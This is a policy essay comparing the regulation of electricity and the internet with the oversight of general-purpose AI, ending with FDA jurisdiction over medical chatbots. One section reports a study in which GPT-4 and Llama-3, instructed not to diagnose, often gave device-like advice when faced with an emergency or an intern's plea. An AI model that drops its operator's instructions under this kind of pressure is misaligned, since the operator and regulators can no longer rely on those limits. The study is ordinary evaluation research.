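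The industry responded in 1968 by founding the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary association that wrote common operating rules. Companies that broke them faced pressure from their peers but no fines. This worked tolerably while most utilities were local monopolies. In the 1990s, the law opened transmission lines to competitors, and compliance became inconsistent, according to Illinois Country Living, a magazine published by electricity cooperatives.

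On 14 August 2003, heavily loaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had not trimmed, and a software fault disabled the alarms in its control room. Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout* reports that some 300 transmission lines failed, more than 50 million people were affected and the economic loss was about $10 billion. NERC's president said in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, "Either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place." Investigators found that companies had broken several rules. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and called first for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. ACHR News (2004) noted that the task force found the blackout's causes "strikingly similar"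 to those of earlier blackouts. The industry had therefore known what could go wrong but had lacked a way to make every company act on it.

Congress gave FERC authority over reliability in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC chose NERC to write and enforce the standards, subject to FERC's approval. This kept the industry's expertise but made the standards enforceable under federal law. From June 2007, companies that violated any of 83 standards faced fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007).

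North America has not had a cascade as large since, though such events are too rare for this to prove much. The clearest failure came in Texas in February 2021, when cold weather shut down power stations and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC and NERC had recommended protecting power stations against cold after a similar freeze in 2011, but had not made it compulsory. The gas wells and pipelines that supplied power stations also froze or lost power, and NERC, which oversaw the whole electricity network, had no authority over them.

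### Smoke, sulphur and carbon dioxide

Pollution from power stations is the clearest case of a gradual risk from electricity, and it has killed far more Americans than electric shock. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from coal-fired stations caused about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans between 1999 and 2007, falling to 1,600 in 2020. Doctors could rarely attribute a particular death to a power station, because the particles mostly worsen heart and lung diseases that have many other causes.

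American cities passed smoke laws from the 1880s, but smoke drifts across city limits. In 1970 a new Clean Air Act required national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became responsible for them. As a cross-cutting regulator, the EPA could act on pollution from power stations, steelworks and cars.

Power companies met some of the early air pollution limits by building taller chimneys. The air near the stations improved, but the sulphur travelled hundreds of miles and fell as acid rain on other states and Canada. Local monitors could record clean air even if total emissions had barely changed. In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, which fell from nearly 16 million tons that year to under 1 million by 2020. The EPA first limited mercury and other toxic pollutants from these stations in 2012. It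 tightened the limits in 2024 and reversed that change in February 2026. EPA (2026) expected the reversal to save $670 million in compliance costs.

Carbon dioxide is harder to control. It does no noticeable harm near the chimney, much of it stays in the air for centuries, and a tonne from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from India. Scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, Congress has funded climate research since the late 1970s but has never directed agencies to limit greenhouse gases. The EPA's authority came instead from a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that these gases count as air pollutants under existing law. In 2009 the agency formally found that they endanger public health and welfare.

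It then spent more than a decade trying to limit emissions from existing power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's 2015 plan before it took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court ruled that the agency could not set limits by requiring the industry as a whole to shift from coal to cleaner sources. The EPA's 2024 standards therefore relied on changes at individual stations. For example, coal-fired stations that planned to operate beyond 2038 would have had to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide from 2032.

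The EPA has since reversed its position. In February 2026 it rescinded the 2009 finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles (GAO, *Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). On 14 September it repealed most of the 2024 power station standards, which it estimates will save $310 billion by 2047. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* lists a proposal to repeal the rest. *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reports that 21 states, the District of Columbia and three cities sued over the September repeal on 1 October. In early November the court had not ruled on the merits, and the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November.

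Power stations produce about a quarter of US carbon dioxide emissions, but EPA (2025) proposed to find that their greenhouse gases "do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution". One of its reasons was that they account for only about 3% of the world's emissions. The Clean Air Act uses the word "significantly", so the agency has to set some threshold. But if 3% is too little, so is the share of almost every other source, and a regulator that judges sources one by one would never limit the total.

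This regulatory gap is structural only if the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power over these emissions, a question the lawsuit bears on. In a separate Supreme Court case, the government has also argued that letting Colorado's courts hear a climate lawsuit would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator". Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, quotes an environmental lawyer who accuses the agency of trying to hold two incompatible positions.

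Emissions from US power stations still fell by about 40% between 2005 and 2023, mainly because gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. Some states also set their own limits. A harm can therefore shrink without an effective national regulator, though this fall depended heavily on the price of gas.

### How long each response took

| Danger | Clear warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
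| Fire and shock from wiring | Mill fires, 1881 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | 16 years |
| Overcharging within a state | Insull's call for regulation, 1898 | State commissions, from 1907 | 9 years |
| Overcharging across state lines | Supreme Court ruling, 1927 | Federal Power Act, 1935 | 8 years |
| Spreading blackouts | Northeast blackout, 1965 | Mandatory standards, 2007 | 42 years |
| Smoke and sulphur | City smoke laws, 1880s | Clean Air Act, 1970 | About 90 years |
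| Carbon dioxide from existing stations | Report to President Johnson, 1965 | No federal limit has yet forced a cut | 61 years so far |

The starting dates are a matter of judgement, but the response to carbon dioxide looks slow under any reasonable choice. Local enforcement worked well against fire and shock because the safety of one house's wiring barely depends on the house next door, so inspectors could control the overall danger by making each building safe. State commissions could likewise control a local monopoly's prices without knowing what customers paid elsewhere.

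Preventing blackouts, acid rain and climate change required looking at combined effects, because a single power line or chimney could meet its own limit and still add to a dangerous total. It also mattered who paid for the damage. Insurers paid for electrical fires and could demand better wiring, whereas power companies paid almost nothing for the damage from their smoke.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

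Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, argues in an essay for CEPA, a think tank, that governments regulated some applications of electricity but never electricity itself, and should treat AI the same way. His history is partly wrong, because state commissions set electricity prices and NERC's standards apply to the grid however customers use the power. He also argues that rules should target specific harms. Mass surveillance, for example, would call for a surveillance law that covers people and machines alike. The history of electricity better supports this second argument, since the wiring code and the Clean Air Act both worked roughly this way.

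The wiring code had an advantage that a general code for AI would lack. Electric current injures people in the same way in a kitchen, a hospital or a factory, so a circuit interrupter can protect them in all three. An AI model's mistakes depend on what people use it for, which favours sector regulators. Engineers have no equivalent device that would stop both bad medical advice and unfair hiring decisions, and the people best placed to recognise either usually work in that field.

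Comparing AI with the electricity grid gives a reason to regulate AI across sectors. A power company has little influence over what its customers do with electricity, but an AI developer's choices affect how a model behaves for every customer. If thousands of firms rely on one model and it has a fault, they could all make the same mistake at once. A regulator that oversaw only banks or only hospitals would see only part of this common-cause failure.

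Critics of the comparison object that electricity does not make decisions. An AI system can choose between actions, pursue a goal over many steps and do things its developer did not expect. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will be as easy to make safe as a circuit, which an inspector can expect to behave the same way from one day to the next. It is a weaker reason to think that sector regulators cannot cope. MCAS also acted without a command from the pilots, and the FAA had all the legal power it needed to examine it. Carbon dioxide from existing power stations involves no decisions by the technology, yet it is the one danger in the table that no federal rule has yet reduced. Its sources are scattered, each is small relative to the total, and Congress never gave anyone a clear duty to limit them.

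Regulators can at least measure carbon dioxide in tonnes and add up the results, but they have no such unit for many of the gradual harms that people fear from AI, such as workers losing skills they no longer practise. A body responsible for the total of such a harm would first have to work out how to measure it.

AI may also leave regulators less time. A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine about environmental and energy policy, compares AI to climate change but warns that some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years rather than decades. Its author does not claim to know how likely those risks are. Delay causes problems even if those experts are wrong, because people come to depend on a technology before the rules arrive. By 1970 the United States relied on hundreds of coal-fired power stations, and Congress applied the Clean Air Act's strictest technology standards only to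 new or substantially modified ones. Some of the older stations ran for another 40 years.

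## What did sector-by-sector rules for the internet catch and miss?

Half of American homes had internet access by 2001, six years after the government fully opened the network to commercial traffic. Electricity took more than 40 years to reach the same share. Lawyers therefore had to decide quickly whether the internet needed its own laws, and they disagreed much as people now disagree about AI.

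### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that it was enough to develop sound general rules of law and apply them to computer networks. He drew a comparison with horses. Many court cases involve them, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But a course on "the law of the horse" would teach law students little, since contract law covers the sales and personal injury law covers the kicks.

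Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers knew enough to do anything more ambitious. Courts had not yet worked out when people could photocopy a journal article, so they had little chance of tailoring rules to a technology that changed every few months. Where nobody knew the best rule, he wanted the law to define property rights clearly and let people bargain.

This advice suits copyright, which was Easterbrook's subject, because an author knows what the work is and can ask for payment. It works less well for harms that people cannot see, since they can't bargain over something they haven't noticed.

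Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who attended the conference where Easterbrook spoke, replied with two such cases. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell pornography, but a website operator in the 1990s could not tell. A shopper would notice an employee who followed them around writing down everything they looked at, but a website can record the same information without the visitor noticing. The same law would therefore protect people less well online.

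In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) traced the difference between regulating the internet and regulating the physical world to code, meaning the software and hardware that make up the internet. Law, social norms, prices and physical barriers such as walls all limit what people do. Online, code replaces the physical barriers. Programmers choose what it allows, and governments can make them choose differently.

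### The early American choice

Congress passed its most important internet law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had protected a rival that did not moderate. A company that tried to remove harmful posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

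Section 230 removed this problem by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. It has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright, but courts read the protection broadly. In 1997 an appeals court held that it covered America Online even after a victim had told the company about false and damaging posts. The law was a horizontal rule because it applied in every industry, but it removed liability instead of adding it.

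In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called on governments to let the private sector lead. It warned that rules for a fast-moving technology were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who directed the work, described the framework as a government commitment not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter.

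But the policy varied by issue. The administration considered government action appropriate against fraud and thought electronic payments might eventually need it too. It left privacy to industry but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies failed to protect people. It was already worried about companies collecting data from children.

Congress then regulated privacy one sector at a time. A 1996 law known as HIPAA led to health privacy rules that most clinics had to follow from 2003. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and a 1999 law covered banks and other financial companies. For most other personal data, the main federal protection was the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

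### The same fact in a clinic and an app

HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. If a woman tells her clinic that she is pregnant, the clinic generally cannot give that information to an advertiser without her written permission. If she enters the same information in a period-tracking app, HIPAA does not stop the app's developer from selling it, because the developer does not belong to any of those groups.

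This gap is structural, because HIPAA applies to certain kinds of organisation rather than to health information wherever it goes.

The FTC can sometimes step in. In 2021 it alleged that Flo Health, whose app more than 100 million people had used, shared data about periods and pregnancies with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. The FTC's case rested on that promise; without it, the agency would have had to prove that the practice was unfair, which is usually harder. Some state laws go further. Washington passed a law in 2023 to cover health data outside HIPAA, and in 2025 a California jury found that Meta had broken a 1967 eavesdropping law by collecting data from Flo's users.

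### What existing law handled well

Online banking needed little new law. A 1978 federal statute usually limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. The bank covers the rest, so it has a good reason to invest in security, much as fire damage gave insurers a reason to demand better wiring. Bank examiners already had the power to inspect banks' computers.

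Ordinary sales law also carried over to the internet fairly easily. Every state had adopted most of a common code for commercial contracts, and in 2000 Congress added that a contract is not invalid merely because it is electronic. The FTC brought its first internet fraud case in 1994, using powers it had held for decades.

In each of these areas Easterbrook was largely right. The victim notices the loss, can usually put a figure on it and has somebody to complain to. The law did less well where the loss fell on someone who could not prevent it. The $50 limit generally does not help customers whom criminals trick into sending money themselves, and a social media company that carries a fraudster's advertisement seldom has to repay the victim. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024.

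### Privacy lost a little at a time

Most disclosures of personal data do no visible harm. The danger comes from combining them. Take a postal district of 10,000 people. Two sexes and 80 years of birthdays give about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and date of birth, so if people are spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else in the district shares yours is:

(1 − 1/58,400)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 84%

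The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%. Sweeney had already used these three details to find the Massachusetts governor's medical record in hospital data that officials believed was anonymous.

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, do this kind of matching on a large scale. The FTC reported in 2014 that one broker had 3,000 data segments on nearly every US consumer. A broker could assemble a detailed profile of someone from shopping records, public registers and apps even if a health regulator, a bank regulator and the FTC each found that the companies they oversaw had obeyed the law. No federal agency was responsible for limiting the total amount anyone could learn about a person.

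### Does social media harm young people's mental health?

The evidence on social media is much more disputed. In one of the best studies pointing to harm, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American college students who had Facebook with those who did not have it yet, as it opened to one college after another between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect other research has found for losing a job.

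An effect of that size is too small to notice in most individuals but could still matter for a population. Suppose the severity of illness follows a bell curve, 10% of students are ill enough to need treatment, and everyone gets worse by 0.085 standard deviations. The share needing treatment rises to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more students per million. Doctors could not tell which of their patients would otherwise have been well, as was also true with Vioxx.

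Experiments with adults also suggest small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who stopped for only one week.

By contrast, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Even that association may not be causal, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of experiments found no reliable effect on mental health.

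These results conflict less than they appear to. The average effect can be near zero even if some teenagers are seriously harmed and others benefit. Experiments in which one person quits cannot show what would happen if all their friends quit too, whereas the Facebook study compared whole colleges. But the students in that study used Facebook some 20 years ago, when it had no endless video feed. The evidence makes some harm likely, especially to vulnerable users, but does not establish that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012.

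Companies had evidence that outsiders lacked. Instagram's researchers told colleagues on a 2019 slide that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta, which owns Instagram, says the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Until the slide leaked in 2021, American regulators had no routine way to learn that the research existed, so they did not meet the second condition of control, the ability to observe the harm.

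### The lawsuits of 2026

American juries began deciding these questions before researchers had settled them. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, and make other changes, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

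A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed. A second Los Angeles test case produced no verdict because Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection in the autumn.

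In the largest case, dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. A week into the trial, in August 2026, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion, paid over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent could lift either. Meta would also hide the number of "likes" from them and pay for an independent auditor who could report concerns to the states.

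The states had no law written for addictive social media, so they relied on COPPA and on general laws against false advertising and unfair competition, roughly as Easterbrook would have advised. Plaintiffs have also tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as endless scrolling rather than over users' posts. Critics object that the features are hard to separate from the posts, because endless scrolling only keeps people on a site if the posts interest them. They also fear that smaller websites could not afford such lawsuits. Techdirt has often criticised Meta, but its *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns supporters of the verdicts.

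A lawsuit also binds only the company that loses or settles. If Meta alone limits teenagers to an hour a day, they may spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. The states tried to deal with this in the settlement. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta will withhold 30% of the money unless YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and together pay a matching amount. Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms agreed to similar terms. A regulator with power over all three companies could have ordered them to make the same changes.

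Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is over 12 times the next largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years (Hong, 2026, *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*). But spread over ten years, it comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the changes to the apps may matter more than the money.

### Laws that apply in every industry

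In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in almost any organisation. It has applied since May 2018 and replaced a weaker EU law from 1995. The pregnant woman's clinic and her app both need a legal basis under the GDPR for using what she told them, and both must meet stricter conditions because the information concerns her health. National data protection authorities, which are cross-cutting regulators, can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

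The GDPR closed the gap in legal power but has done less to reduce tracking. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors just after it took effect, but the number had recovered by the end of 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that it drove about a third of apps from Google's app store, probably including some useful apps along with intrusive ones. Enforcement has also been slow, partly because the authority in the country where a company has its European base leads the case, and many of the largest companies have theirs in Ireland.

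Apple had a more immediate effect in 2021, when it changed its code to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. By January 2025, GDPR fines against all companies had totalled only about €5.9 billion. Lost revenue is not the same as a fine, but the comparison supports Lessig's point that whoever controls the code, here a private company, can regulate people's behaviour.

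The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes beyond personal data. Since August 2023, it has required platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out yearly assessments of the "systemic risks" their services create. The term covers broad social harms, such as threats to elections, public health or children's well-being, whether or not they spread from one system to another. Platforms must then reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

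The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can work quickly against a single feature. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok made a binding commitment 105 days later to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for transparency failures, including a misleading "verified" badge and obstacles to researchers.

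Cases about a platform's basic design or business take longer. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that design features of Instagram and Facebook encouraged addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. It reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in November, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that officials wanted the company to change its feed.

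A third preliminary finding, on 3 December, concerned fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta had identified it each year, as the law requires, but in the Commission's view had not done enough about it. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this finding, which Meta can still contest.

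The DSA also assesses risks mainly platform by platform. If a teenager spends an hour a night on each of four apps, each company may reasonably conclude that its hour is harmless, though four hours may not be. The Commission and national regulators publish a yearly report on the most common risks across platforms. But they have no limit on total harm to divide among the companies, whereas the officials certifying Concorde had such a limit for aircraft failures.

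Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives similar work to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Campaigners for the law often cited Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14. A coroner found in 2022 that online material about self-harm and suicide had contributed to her death. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from such material, and pornography sites have had to check visitors' ages. Ofcom's fines that year were modest, though it fined one pornography company £1 million.

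Age checks were also the answer to the first of Lessig's two cases. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sending indecent material to children online, partly because most websites had no affordable way to check ages. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The technology had improved, but many sites used it only when the law required it.

### Why did the law come so late?

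There were early warnings, but less agreement about what they proved. In 2017, Britain's Royal Society for Public Health surveyed nearly 1,500 people aged 14 to 24, who rated Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health. A survey of opinions is weak evidence of cause, but it brought the problem to officials' attention.

| Harm | Public warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
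| Websites collecting young children's data, US | White House framework, 1997 | COPPA in force, 2000 | 3 years |
| Companies collecting everyone else's data, US | FTC's request for a law, 2000 | No general federal law | 26 years so far |
| Harm to young social media users, EU | Royal Society survey, 2017 | DSA applied to large platforms, 2023 | 6 years |
| The same, UK | Royal Society survey, 2017 | Child safety duties in force, 2025 | 8 years |
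| The same, US | Royal Society survey, 2017 | Lawsuits, but no general federal law | 9 years so far |

Counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over, would add 11 years to each of the last three rows.

The long delay in American privacy law was mostly a political choice. In 2000 the FTC checked whether self-regulation was working, which was more or less the re-evaluation that the White House had promised. It found that only 20% of a random sample of busy websites followed all four basic privacy practices at least in part. Its commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress did not act. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill's supporters could not agree on whether it should override state laws or when individuals could sue.

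The gap still came from dividing regulation by sector, and politics kept it open. A country that relies on sector regulators needs a legislature willing to extend their powers when a problem falls outside all of their jurisdictions.

Social media is a harder case for critics of sector regulation. The EU had a horizontal privacy law from 1995, but it also took until 2023 to regulate how platforms' designs affect young people. A company can follow the GDPR's rules on personal data and still run a feed that keeps a child awake until 3am. A horizontal law can miss a gradual harm as easily as a sectoral one if legislators wrote it to address a different harm.

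Sectoral law probably added to the American delay. COPPA protects children only up to their thirteenth birthday, and no federal agency had a duty to study what social media did to teenagers or the right to demand the companies' research each year. Congress therefore depended on a leak for this information. Even then, the House did not vote on a child safety bill that the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024. Some opponents feared that the bill would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, a serious objection because American courts have struck down such laws before. In August 2026 the campaigner Sacha Haworth told The Journal that only Congress could make the protections in Meta's settlement permanent and extend them to every platform.

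Congress has moved much faster when a harm was easy to picture. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. About a year later, Congress passed a law protecting video-rental records. Legislators who respond to conspicuous incidents tend to write narrow laws for the industry involved, which partly explains why American privacy law is divided by sector.

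## When does a general-purpose AI system escape a sector regulator's powers?

American health privacy law depends on who holds the information, so a period-tracking app can fall outside it. The FDA's power over software depends on what the software is intended to do. A company that sells an app to detect skin cancer is subject to FDA regulation, but one that sells a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even though people send chatbots photos of their moles and ask whether they are cancerous.

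### How software becomes a medical device

Up to four questions decide whether the FDA reviews a piece of software before people use it.

1. *Does its maker intend it for a medical purpose?* Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Other software is not a device, however much it affects anyone's health.
2. *Has Congress excluded it?* The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the definition. One is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. Another is some *clinical decision support*, software that advises doctors, provided that the doctor can check the basis for each recommendation and need not rely on it. Software that advises patients or analyses medical images does not qualify.
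3. *Does the FDA choose to enforce the law?* The agency announces in guidance that it will leave some low-risk devices alone.
4. *How dangerous could it be?* Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence of their own, rather as drugs do.

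Suppose an app and a chatbot examine the same photograph of a mole, and both answer that it may be melanoma and a doctor should see it this week. The app's maker sells it for detecting cancer, so the FDA can regulate it as a medical device. The exclusion for decision support doesn't apply, because the app analyses an image and advises a patient. The chatbot's developer offers it for writing, coding and general questions, and warns users not to rely on it for diagnosis. The FDA normally doesn't treat the chatbot as intended for medical use, so it doesn't assess how accurate the chatbot is about moles.

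The rule is sensible because, if every product people used for diagnosis counted as a device, the FDA would have to license medical textbooks, search engines and bathroom scales.

However, a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a product falls under a regulator's powers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invited users to upload their medical records, but said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by two students, points out that the FDA can infer a maker's intent from other evidence, including the product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it.

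### What happened when researchers told models to obey the rules

A developer might try to stay outside the FDA's powers by instructing its model not to act like a medical device. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested how well this works with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, using versions from May and October 2024.

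The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It could support a professional's judgement but not replace it. Giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

They then made three requests in each of five medical fields. The first was for advice on preventive care. The second described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, the user was an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded for help. The researchers ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request. They repeated the exercise with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

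| Request | GPT-4: share of responses that were device-like | Llama-3: share of responses that were device-like |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final response) | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall emergency rates, and it more than doubled Llama-3's rate for the intern's plea, so explaining the rules at greater length did not reliably help. With only 25 responses, a measured rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to 70%.

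Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this seems inconsistent with their list of selected recommendations, where Llama-3's output included aspirin for a stroke, an allergic reaction and an overdose. Doctors normally withhold aspirin from a stroke patient until a scan has ruled out bleeding.

Both models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a replication with current ones. Newer models generally follow instructions better, which might lower the rates. But a company has no particular reason to give a consumer chatbot such instructions, and strict obedience to them would have drawbacks. For example, GPT-4 advised giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and a bystander to an overdose needs a specific directive.

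Whether a model is legally a device depends first on what its maker intended, and the study measured only the model's output. A model can therefore produce device-like output in every emergency without legally being a device.

### The FDA's position

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-based devices, according to Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In*, but none for mental health. Most of the devices analyse medical images, a task that a company can define and test in advance.

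In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as products intended to diagnose, treat or otherwise medically address a psychiatric condition. The committee's chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The experts therefore concentrated on products the FDA had yet to approve and largely set aside the chatbots that people with depression were already using.

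The FDA then issued two guidance documents in January 2026, one on decision support and one on wellness products. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the FDA, unusually, did not ask for public comment first.

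The FDA's wellness guidance still leaves low-risk products alone, and Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to avoid claims about specific diseases. A chatbot that offers to help people manage stress is thus in a safer legal position than one that offers to treat anxiety, even if the conversations are identical. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight, for example if they suggest use in time-critical decisions. A model sold for handling the emergencies in the Weissman study would probably still count as a device.

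In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it does not settle which functions make a chatbot a medical device, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The agency also chose not to address whether it would need new legal powers, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

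The paper deals more directly with devices that a manufacturer builds on another company's model. The manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and the model's developer may voluntarily file information with the FDA. If the developer updates the model, the device may behave differently, so the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect such changes. The FDA therefore has power over the manufacturer that supplies hospitals, but little routine contact with the developer that can change the underlying model.

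Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports other critics' doubts about whether the FDA has authority over AI that can do a doctor's job, since the states license doctors.

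ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI bases the list on expert judgement rather than injury counts.

The problem extends beyond the United States. EU law also requires a device's maker to define its purpose and then identify and reduce the risks of using it for that purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities conflict with this method even after a company adapts the model to one medical task. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority faces a similar limit when people ask a general chatbot about their pensions.

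### Utah's acne prescriptions

An AI system fits sectoral oversight much better if it does only one task. In October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

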